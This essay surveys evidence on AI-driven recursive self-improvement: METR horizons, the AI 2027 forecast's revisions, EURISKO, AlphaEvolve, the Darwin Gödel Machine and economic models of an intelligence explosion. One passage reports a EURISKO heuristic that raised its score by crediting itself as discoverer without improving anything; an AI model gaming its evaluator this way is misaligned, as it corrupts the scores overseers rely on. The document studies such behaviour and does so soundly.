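Nathan Lambert, then a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, disputed the forecast's account of what follows the superhuman coder. In *Brakes on an Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he expected AI to become very good at engineering but doubted that research would speed up to match, because experiments need scarce computing power and training improves narrow, checkable skills more readily than the judgment that opens up new lines of research. AI 2027 had already allowed for limited computing power, so its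 superhuman coders sped up research only fivefold, much less than they sped up coding. Whether fivefold is realistic depends on how much a shortage of computing power limits research, and METR's curve offers no evidence on that.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

Kwa and colleagues checked whether tidy tasks had made the models look more capable than they were. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved about as fast on both.

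OpenAI and Google have since released data on their own work. Naam uses it to estimate that models inside the companies reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allowed for vague requests and faulty tools. The horizons he infers from the models' general test scores are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure and 41 times longer than the Google one. He calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario overestimates the length of real tasks that models can complete by a factor of more than 100.

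Much of the gap may come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. When METR tested models on problems from its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the models performed about as well as the contractors' times would predict. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own experts would need, adjusting for this difference would reduce a 33-fold gap to about two- to sevenfold.

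That correction does not explain Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. Researchers may have handed over harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. Benchmark scores may also have risen faster than performance on real work, as happened with hospital X-rays. The figures cover a few months at one company, so they are weak evidence of a long-run rate, but they concern AI research, the work the forecast is about.

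METR's November update points to the same weakness. METR had models design new AI evaluations, a task close to its own research, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the case for AI as a normal technology, told *MIT Technology Review* that he was not surprised. The results are evidence against step 2 of the five steps from a score to a transformed world, the step from the tested skill to work that nobody scores. They do not show that the curve for programming has stopped rising.

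### How the forecast has fared

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its scenario against the events of 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the scenario predicted that coding agents would score 85% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best actual scores were about 75%. The scenario placed the superhuman coder 23 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would take about 35 months and arrive in March 2028.

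The forecasters had by then moved their dates later. They had also replaced the superhuman coder with a slightly different milestone, the Automated Coder, which arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo put the median date for that milestone in late 2029.

Three months later he brought it forward to mid-2028. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that METR's new tasks and the latest models had led him to expect the horizon to double every four months instead of every five and a half. He had also reduced the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That reduction removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate, so a sizeable part of the revision came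 from his judgment about one model rather than from the curve.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasting method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree strongly about whether the curve should bend upward. The forecasters were conceding much of what titotal had argued. They now preferred to extrapolate the uplift that programmers at AI companies get from AI, and also tried using the companies' revenue. Their forecast dates moved only slightly earlier.

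The largest revision came in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported the near-doubling in the company's pace of progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the AI-driven part of the acceleration five months ahead of the original scenario. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, decades earlier than the typical answer in surveys of experts.

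Mowshowitz also takes the possibility seriously but is less sure. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he thinks forecasters should have shortened their timelines months earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from METR's published assessment, and quotes a sceptic who complains that the assessment "is missing too much".

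The forecasters deserve credit for publishing their reasons with each revision and for changing their minds in both directions. The revisions also show how loosely the evidence constrains the date. Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher was about 2030 until the assessment of Anthropic came out. That report was the biggest single reason he then moved it to 2027.

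## EURISKO and later programs that improve themselves

The AI 2027 forecast depends on AI systems getting better at building their successors. Researchers have been writing small programs based on this idea since the 1970s. Such a program changes some of its own methods, checks whether the change helped, and repeats. None has set off an intelligence explosion, but they are the most direct experiments on whether AI can speed up its own improvement (step 4).

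### AM and its falling hit rate

Douglas Lenat wrote AM (Automated Mathematician) for his doctorate at Stanford. He gave it 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and intersection, and 243 heuristics for proposing and judging new ones. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) explains how these rules led AM to prime numbers. One rule was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, which took AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme cases, which led it to the numbers with only two divisors, the primes. AM later produced its own version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

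After about 200 discoveries, the proportion of good concepts among AM's new ones, which Lenat called the hit rate, fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. The program spent its time on ideas such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat suspected that rules written for sets worked poorly for arithmetic. He added some new rules, but the hit rate rose only slightly.

Lenat (1983) later gave a fuller explanation in *EURISKO*. AM stored each concept as a short test in the programming language Lisp. The test for a set of sets, for example, checked that an object was a set and that all its members were sets. AM made new concepts by altering such tests, perhaps replacing "set" with "list", and then looked for examples that passed the altered test. This often worked because Lisp is closely related to mathematics, so many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two of code. As AM built concepts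 on top of other concepts, the definitions grew to half a page, and small alterations mostly produced nonsense. Lenat conceded that this explanation made AM's success look much more like a fluke.

In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) recalled that AM had seemed to some observers to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", but no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. The easy discoveries had come first, as in the first-step fallacy.

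### Rules that rewrite rules

Lenat began EURISKO in 1976 in response to AM's decline. It stored heuristics in the same format as other concepts, so one heuristic could modify another. In one run, EURISKO applied a rule that recommended generalising any operation that had often succeeded, and replaced an "and" with an "or" in the conditions of a heuristic called H12. The new version came up for consideration much more often but was relevant no more often than the original, so EURISKO deleted it. The program then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, and kept one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

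For years most of the new heuristics were useless or worse. Each had an "if" part and a "then" part, some of them more than a page long, so EURISKO had AM's problem in a more severe form. Over about six years, Lenat divided these parts into dozens of smaller, labelled pieces, and the average length of a piece fell from 60 lines of code to three. Automatic changes then began to produce useful heuristics again, and EURISKO learned to propose some further divisions itself. But after about 500 hours on mathematics it had found only 11 valuable new heuristics, and none was both powerful and specific to set theory or number theory.

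Lenat also allowed EURISKO to edit the loop that controlled the whole program, but this always caused bugs. One new heuristic quickly earned almost the highest possible score. Lenat found that it did nothing except add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. The heuristics could change any code, including any safeguard against this trick, so he put a small part of the program where they could not modify it. A program that can rewrite its own scoring rules may raise its score without improving, which is one reason later designers kept the evaluator fixed.

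### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success came in Traveller, a science-fiction war game in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet. Lenat, who had never played it, typed in 146 concepts from the rules and a starting fleet of twenty large ships, then had the program simulate battles. After each battle, EURISKO compared the two fleets and wrote rules that would have favoured the winner. By Johnson's account, it simulated some 10,000 battles over 1,300 hours of computer time.

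The resulting fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the opponent sank 50 of EURISKO's ships in four exchanges of fire but lost 19 of its 20. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won again.

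Each morning Lenat went through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He credited the win 60% to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and said that neither could have won alone. The program's main contribution was finding loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit killed only one. Lenat thought the game suited the program because people had explored so few of the possible designs. But a similar, less extreme fleet came second in 1981, so at least one person had been exploring the same kind of design.

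The second victory is better evidence of self-improvement than the first. The organisers announced the final rules for 1982 only about a week before the tournament, and Lenat said that a week would not have been enough the year before. Several of EURISKO's general heuristics still applied, including one that the best choice in fleet design is usually near, but not at, an extreme. This suggests that the program had become better at designing fleets, as well as finding one good one. But Lenat also had a year's more experience with the game, and nobody tested how well a fresh copy of EURISKO would do in the same week.

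### What EURISKO lacked

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), traced AM's limits to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. They put much of the blame on representation, the form in which a program stores its ideas, because small changes to the code have to correspond to sensible changes in meaning. This explanation fits the decline in AM's hit rate, but it was made after the fact. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed.

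Lenat concluded that AI programs learned slowly because they knew so little. He started Cyc, a project to enter common knowledge into a computer by hand until the program knew enough to learn by reading and asking questions. Hanson found this plausible when he and Yudkowsky argued about the case in 2008, in posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He thought that the amount a system knows matters more than its design, and that knowledge accumulates gradually. Yudkowsky replied that EURISKO lacked "insight", his term for the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of the possibilities in a search. He thought that access to its own heuristics helped the program little without insight, while a program that had insight might improve very quickly. One reader of his post *Recursion Magic* asked what evidence there was that insight would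 help at all in creating intelligence.

Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore agreed that the ability to rewrite oneself is not enough, but the development of language models did not clearly support either one's view of what else was needed. Those models did need enormous amounts of knowledge, as Hanson would have expected, but they acquired it by training on text rather than having it entered by hand. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM whose predictions were better* interprets Hanson as having thought that each skill would need its own engineering, which was not the case for language models. Yudkowsky has since written that he was surprised by how little architectural complexity they needed. He now thinks that more computing power could bring AI to human level or somewhat beyond without recursive self-improvement, which he once thought such rapid gains would require.

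### AlphaEvolve

Language models also removed one of EURISKO's main difficulties. They can make sensible changes to long programs, whereas EURISKO's changes worked only on short pieces of code. Google DeepMind used this ability in AlphaEvolve, which it announced in May 2025.

A user gives AlphaEvolve a description of a problem, a simple program that solves it badly, and an evaluator, which is code that scores proposed solutions. The system keeps a population of programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a cycle in which a language model alters some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the results, and the best become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve can also revise the instructions it gives the language model, but the model, the goal and the evaluator stay fixed.

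*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists applications of AlphaEvolve including data-centre scheduling, circuit design and faster code for multiplying matrices. Google DeepMind reported that one of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rules recovers 0.7% of Google's computing capacity on average. AlphaEvolve also made a calculation used in training Gemini, Google's family of language models, 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, this is a small case of an AI system helping to produce its own successor. Ten such cuts would shorten training by less than 10%. AlphaEvolve's developers described the gains as moderate and said each round of feedback takes months.

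AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about three-quarters of some fifty mathematical problems and improved on it for a fifth. The matches do not necessarily mean that the method had reached its limit, because some of the known solutions may be the best possible. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system built by outsiders, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

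People still have to decide what the evaluator should reward, which can take most of the effort. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state and adjusting the scoring so that the system would produce valid solutions.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to EURISKO because it rewrites the program that does the rewriting. It is named after the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. That program would change its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests.

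Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the code that gives it tools and a way of working. In each round the system chooses an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent studies the records of its own test runs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to make it. The system then tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. The agents are not allowed to change the language model, the benchmarks or the rules for choosing which agent to modify.

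After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench Verified, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On another programming benchmark, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 problems used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The system had chosen the best agent partly for its results on those 50 problems, so the smaller gain is the better estimate. Among other changes, the agents had given themselves more precise editing tools and had begun making several attempts at a problem and picking the best.

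The agents also improved on benchmarks that were not used to develop them. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent developed on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, where it scored 24.5%.

### Improving a component and improving the improver

| | EURISKO | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may change | Concepts, heuristics and most of its own code | Programs that solve the user's problem | A coding agent's tools and methods, including those it uses to edit itself |
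| What judges a change | Simulations, built-in scoring rules and Lenat | An evaluator, usually the user's | Programming benchmarks |
| What stays fixed | A small protected part of the code | The language model, the goal and the evaluator | The language model, the benchmarks and the selection rules |

When AlphaEvolve finds a faster way to multiply matrices, it improves one component, as measured by a fixed score. The next search may run on slightly faster computers, but AlphaEvolve is no better at searching. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the improver itself to improve, so that the same effort later produces larger gains, or at least gains that do not shrink as the problems get harder.

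A rising score doesn't show that a program is getting better at making improvements, because it can accumulate improvements without doing so. A better test would give the old and new versions of the improver the same starting agent, language model and computing budget, let each work without human help, and compare how well the resulting agents solve unfamiliar problems. If the new version produced the better agent, the improver would have improved, but evidence of acceleration would require similar or larger advantages over several generations.

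Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment close to the first part of this test. In one version of their system, the original agent made all the changes, while in the full version the improved agents made them. Progress tapered off quickly with the original agent, and the full system reached higher scores on both benchmarks. This is better evidence of a system getting better at improving itself than anything from EURISKO or AlphaEvolve. However, the experiment covers only programming, which is needed both to edit the agent and to solve the test problems. It also doesn't show that the improvements came faster as the run went on.

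Even in programming, an agent's score is an imperfect guide to how good its descendants will be. In the SWE-bench run, two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that measures the success of an agent's whole line of descendants. This measures the agent's ability to produce improvements more directly, although its descendants may also do well by luck.

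Hyperagents may change more of itself than comparable systems of 2026. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), it can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and its performance improved in several fields. Its developers report that improvements to that procedure, such as a lasting memory and a record of past results, carried over between fields. If other researchers can reproduce this, it would answer part of the objection that the Darwin Gödel Machine had only become better at programming. It would also be an advance on EURISKO, which broke whenever it edited its own control loop.

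None of these systems retrains its language model, so a plateau in one of them is weak evidence that a laboratory able to retrain its model would also plateau. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, their best agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 50.0% to 59.5% without any further search. The original agent scored only 19.0% with the newer model, so the higher score also depended on the tools and methods that the search had found. Lenat also got past AM's plateau by changing how the program stored its ideas, which restored much of the hit rate in EURISKO.

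In both cases, though, people removed the limit. Lenat spent about six years on the new representation, and Anthropic trained the new model. An AI company could make such work part of the self-improvement loop by having its AI systems design and train their successors.

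## When a self-improvement loop sustains itself

An AI company whose systems designed and trained their own successors would have the arrangement that Good described in 1965. An intelligence explosion would not necessarily follow, although Good thought it "unquestionably" would. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% more capable than itself, the second designs one that is 5% more capable than itself, and each later gain is half the size of the one before. Every machine in the series designs a better one, as in Good's argument, but none is as much as 22% more capable than the first.

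### Chalmers's extra premise and Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Chalmers saw that Good's argument needed another premise, and rebuilt it in three steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). First, people will create AI as intelligent as themselves within centuries. Second, that AI will lead within decades to a more intelligent kind, which he called AI+. Third, AI+ will lead within further decades to AI++, which is as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each step assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next system.

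The explosion comes from the last step, which depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He defended it by arguing that Alan Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person, yet helped design the computer, while the average person designed nothing important. But Turing worked when the main ideas of computing were still undiscovered. His example shows that a better designer can achieve far more at one stage, whereas the explosion requires the relation to hold over many generations. Chalmers listed diminishing returns among the obstacles that might prevent this.

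David Thorstad, also a philosopher, argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the growth an intelligence explosion requires is implausible. The claim that general intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate is extraordinary, he says, and needs correspondingly strong evidence. He also gives reasons to expect that growth will not keep accelerating. Ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, one slow part can hold back a whole process, and hardware has physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has also tended to bring only linear improvement at tasks such as chess.

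The best-known evidence that ideas become harder to find comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who calculated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. Over those 43 years, density doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. If each doubling of density had also doubled research effort, chipmakers would have had far more than they needed to keep up the pace, and progress would have sped up. AI systems, unlike chips, increasingly do research, so harder ideas slow the self-improvement loop but don't necessarily stop it. The outcome depends on how much research effort each improvement adds.

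### The elasticity condition

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors turned this question into a condition that researchers can try to measure, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Their basic model has four parts:

- Algorithmic efficiency, A, is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. The power needed to match GPT-2 on its original training measure fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so by that measure A rose 700-fold.
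- Capability, C, rises with A and with the computing power used for training.
- Research labour, L, is the work of human researchers.
- New improvements, written Ȧ, are the amount by which A rises in a given period. They depend on L, C and the existing level of A.

The model holds research labour and computing power fixed, because the question is whether AI could keep progress accelerating without more of either.

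Algorithmic efficiency affects new improvements in two ways. Past discoveries directly make the next ones easier, by providing better tools, or harder, by using up the obvious ideas. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more improvements. Elasticity measures each effect as the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The elasticities along a chain multiply, and separate routes add up, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is:

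(effect of A on Ȧ) + (effect of A on C) × (effect of C on Ȧ) > 1

The total has to exceed one because growth is a percentage of the existing level. When A is 1% higher, new improvements have to be 1% larger just to keep the growth rate the same.

Suppose a 1% rise in A directly adds 0.3% to new improvements and also raises capability by 0.5%, and that a 1% rise in capability adds 0.8% to new improvements. The total elasticity is then 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.7. Each time A doubles, its growth rate falls to 2^(0.7 − 1), or about 0.81, of what it was. After ten doublings, the growth rate is an eighth of its original value.

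If AI becomes more useful to researchers, so that each 1% of capability adds 2% to new improvements, the total elasticity is 0.3 + 0.5 × 2, or 1.3. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 1.23, so after ten doublings growth is eight times as fast. Good's argument gives a reason to think that more capable AI produces more improvements. That happens in both examples, but growth accelerates only in the second.

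If the total stayed at 1.3 and A was tripling each year at the start, A would reach infinity in about three years under this equation. Ord shows that this result depends heavily on the equation's form. If new improvements were proportional to A × log A instead of a power of A, growth would eventually outpace any exponential but never reach infinity. He also emphasises how long each round of the loop takes. A company that needs three months to train each successor completes eight rounds in two years, and eight finite gains add up to a finite gain. Infinite growth would require the length of each round to shrink rapidly toward zero.

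### The calibration

To apply the condition to real data, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged it as a product of three numbers:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of A on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which includes people, experiments and AI researchers. One estimate assumes that both had been tripling each year, which gives a return of one. At that return, research effort has to double every time efficiency doubles, or efficiency growth slows.

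Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Models trained with more computing power score higher on it, and from the size of that effect they estimated that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort. They put the threshold at 15% more research productivity for each ECI point, though with compounding it is nearer 17%. By their threshold, Anthropic would meet the condition if replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher, made its research at least 15% more productive.

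The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). At that rate, a doubling of efficiency raises research effort by 48% instead of the required 100%. Meeting the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the 16 points.

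Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and some of its weaknesses suggest that even 9% is too high. They think the staff very probably overestimated their own productivity. The survey also asked about the work people do, which is only part of research. A fourfold gain in that work would raise total research effort less than fourfold unless the supply of chips for experiments also grew.

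Other weaknesses could make the estimate too low. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and the gain from each new point has probably been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

The assumed return to research matters even more. Estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold a year for the main stage of training to tenfold for the whole development process. If the tenfold figure were right and research effort still tripled, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point. The 9% estimate would then exceed the threshold, and the acceleration would sustain itself. The calibration is therefore weak evidence that the loop has not yet reached that stage.

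### Naam's larger shortfall

Naam concluded in September 2026 that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he calls this figure a tentative calibration and attributes the loop's weakness to diminishing returns at every step of improving AI. On Cunningham's figures, the loop would have to be about 1.8 times stronger.

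The two figures differ mainly because they are based on different estimates of how much AI helps research. The table uses Cunningham's model and varies only the rise in research effort over the same 16 ECI points.

| Rise in research effort | Gain per ECI point | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 11.7 times | 17% | none |
| 4 times | 9% | 1.8-fold |
| 2 times | 4% | 3.6-fold |
| 1.6 times | 3% | 5.2-fold |
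| 1.3 times | 2% | 9.4-fold |

Naam's range corresponds to a rise in research effort of roughly 1.3 to 1.6 times. He reports that OpenAI's use of tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes) rose 124-fold per researcher, while the number of experiments per researcher rose only 1.6-fold. If experiments were a good measure of research effort, the shortfall would be about fivefold. They are an imperfect measure because better AI might help a researcher run fewer and better experiments. OpenAI's gain also did not necessarily occur over the same 16 points. Still, the number of experiments is a closer measure of research output than engineers' estimates of their own speed.

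Another method that Cunningham and colleagues describe also gives a shortfall of this size. Older estimates imply that an extra ECI point has about the same effect as running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI researcher. More copies raise total research effort only in proportion to their share of the research budget. If that share were a tenth, each ECI point would add 1.5% to 3% to research effort, a tenth to a fifth of the 15% required. The tenth is only an illustration, because AI companies do not publish the share. If running AI researchers took up the whole budget, each point would add 15% to 30%, enough to meet the threshold.

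### After full automation

People who expect an explosion are mostly talking about that later stage, when AI does all of the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), concluded that software would then probably improve faster than the research effort needed for further improvements would grow. Each time AI becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and progress accelerates if the return to research is greater than one.

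*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that the return is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if the return stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

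Eth and Davidson also co-wrote this paper, so it is not an independent check on their work. The paper's conclusion is compatible with Cunningham's because the two papers mostly concern different stages. Chan and colleagues accept that AI had not yet raised research productivity enough to trigger an explosion, though they think the newest systems are getting close.

Cunningham, however, assumes a return of exactly one. After full automation, progress would accelerate if the return were slightly higher and slow down if it were slightly lower. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who estimated their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

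Even a reliable estimate of the return would not determine how quickly progress sped up, because the return combines how much extra progress comes from adding researchers with how quickly ideas become harder to find. Naam objects that Chan and colleagues assume doubling the research workforce would make software improve 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume it would improve less than twice as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work.

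If the return to research is 1.4 and software efficiency is initially tripling each year, the time progress takes to reach ten times its original pace depends on how much a larger workforce speeds it up. It takes 2.1 years if doubling the workforce makes software improve 2.6 times as fast, 2.9 years if it doubles the rate of improvement, and 5.7 years if it raises the rate by 41%. Progress accelerates in all three cases, but the slowest would give governments about three and a half more years to respond than the fastest.

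Naam goes further and doubts that large numbers of AI agents add much at all. Doubling output takes four times as many agents if output grows with the square root of their number, and 1,024 times as many if it grows with the tenth root. He thinks the best evidence on large teams points to returns at least as poor as logarithmic, where each tenfold increase in agents adds at most the same fixed gain. That is a good reason to doubt that a million copies of a model could solve a problem far beyond one copy. But much of AI research consists of separate problems that agents can work on in parallel, and Naam accepts that output on independent jobs can grow in proportion to the number of agents.

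### Human judgement

Any essential input that stays scarce could stop the loop before it reaches these speeds. One such input may be the judgement of human researchers. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their usual speed, research could become at most ten times as fast.

Naam cites OpenAI figures showing that its models completed, without human help, 86% of research tasks that would have taken a person less than 15 minutes. If success on each task were independent, a model would complete twenty such tasks in a row without help only about 5% of the time. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that the loop is likely to lose strength, because adding agents and computing power also adds repetition and waste.

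Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, in an argument quoted by Noahpinion. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly. He says both reward persistence and the ability to connect ideas from neighbouring fields, and both have answers that are easy to check. A researcher can check whether a change makes training faster by timing it, but it is harder to check whether spending half a year on one line of research instead of another was the right decision.

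AI may also be able to improve only some parts of the process. Suppose training a model takes two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI can make only the second more efficient. Even if the second step no longer needed any computing power, the total would fall by only half, and progress would then stall until somebody improved the first. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

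METR found a similar pattern when it had AI agents compete to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Returns diminished much more slowly for human contributors, whose work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general.

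### Computing power for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and most of the computing power used for AI development goes to these tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for the final training of its models.

A shortage of chips would matter less if better thinking could replace some experiments. Economists would then call AI labour and computing power substitutes. If every experiment instead needs a fixed amount of both, the two are perfect complements, and once all the available chips are in use, adding another million AI researchers does not speed up the research.

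Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested both possibilities in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data from four leading AI companies. In their baseline model, labour and computing power were highly substitutable, which would leave room for an explosion driven by software alone. When they allowed for the possibility that experiments need to grow along with the largest AI systems, they estimated that labour and computing power were perfect complements, which would rule out such an explosion.

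The results can differ this much because the largest training runs have grown so quickly. Suppose a company's computing power for experiments grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's stock of AI chips has, while the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold. The number of experiments the company can run at a tenth of the size of the largest model then falls by about a quarter each year.

It therefore matters whether small experiments predict what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed. Some methods work only at large scale, but researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and AI might help them do it better.

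Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that experts disagree so much mainly because the evidence is poor. An AI company could collect better evidence by randomly giving some teams more staff and others more chips, then comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both.

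### Data and training compute

AI systems have learned largely from text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. When a program can check the answers, companies can have models generate their own training data. A model might write a million mathematics problems with solutions, and its developers would keep only those that pass the check. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that this works fairly well for mathematics and programming. It is harder in biology, where checking an answer may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A data shortage is therefore more likely to hold back AI's wider abilities than the programming ability that the loop starts with.

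Better algorithms may also help little without more computing power for training. In a 2025 study, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved faster for large models than for small ones, at about 2.5-fold a year compared with 1.5-fold. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme formula, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute. With training compute fixed at 10 units, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 20 adds nothing.

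Gundlach's finding also weakens the calibration, which assumes that better algorithms raise ECI scores exactly as more computing power does. But it does not show that progress would stop if computing power stayed fixed. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to train larger models every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at the existing size.

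In practice, the supply of chips and data is not fixed, because more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more of both, which makes AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues show that these economic loops could push the system past the threshold even if the software loop fell short, although factories and data centres take much longer to build than software. When METR estimated that Anthropic's pace of improvement had nearly doubled, some sceptics credited this kind of investment, because the company's spending on computing power was growing even faster, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*.

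### Faster benchmark gains without faster economic growth

The elasticity condition covers only the abilities that help improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, useful for research on algorithms, from broad capability, useful in the rest of the economy. AI could become much better at writing efficient training code, and so speed up its own development, without becoming much better at running a construction project.

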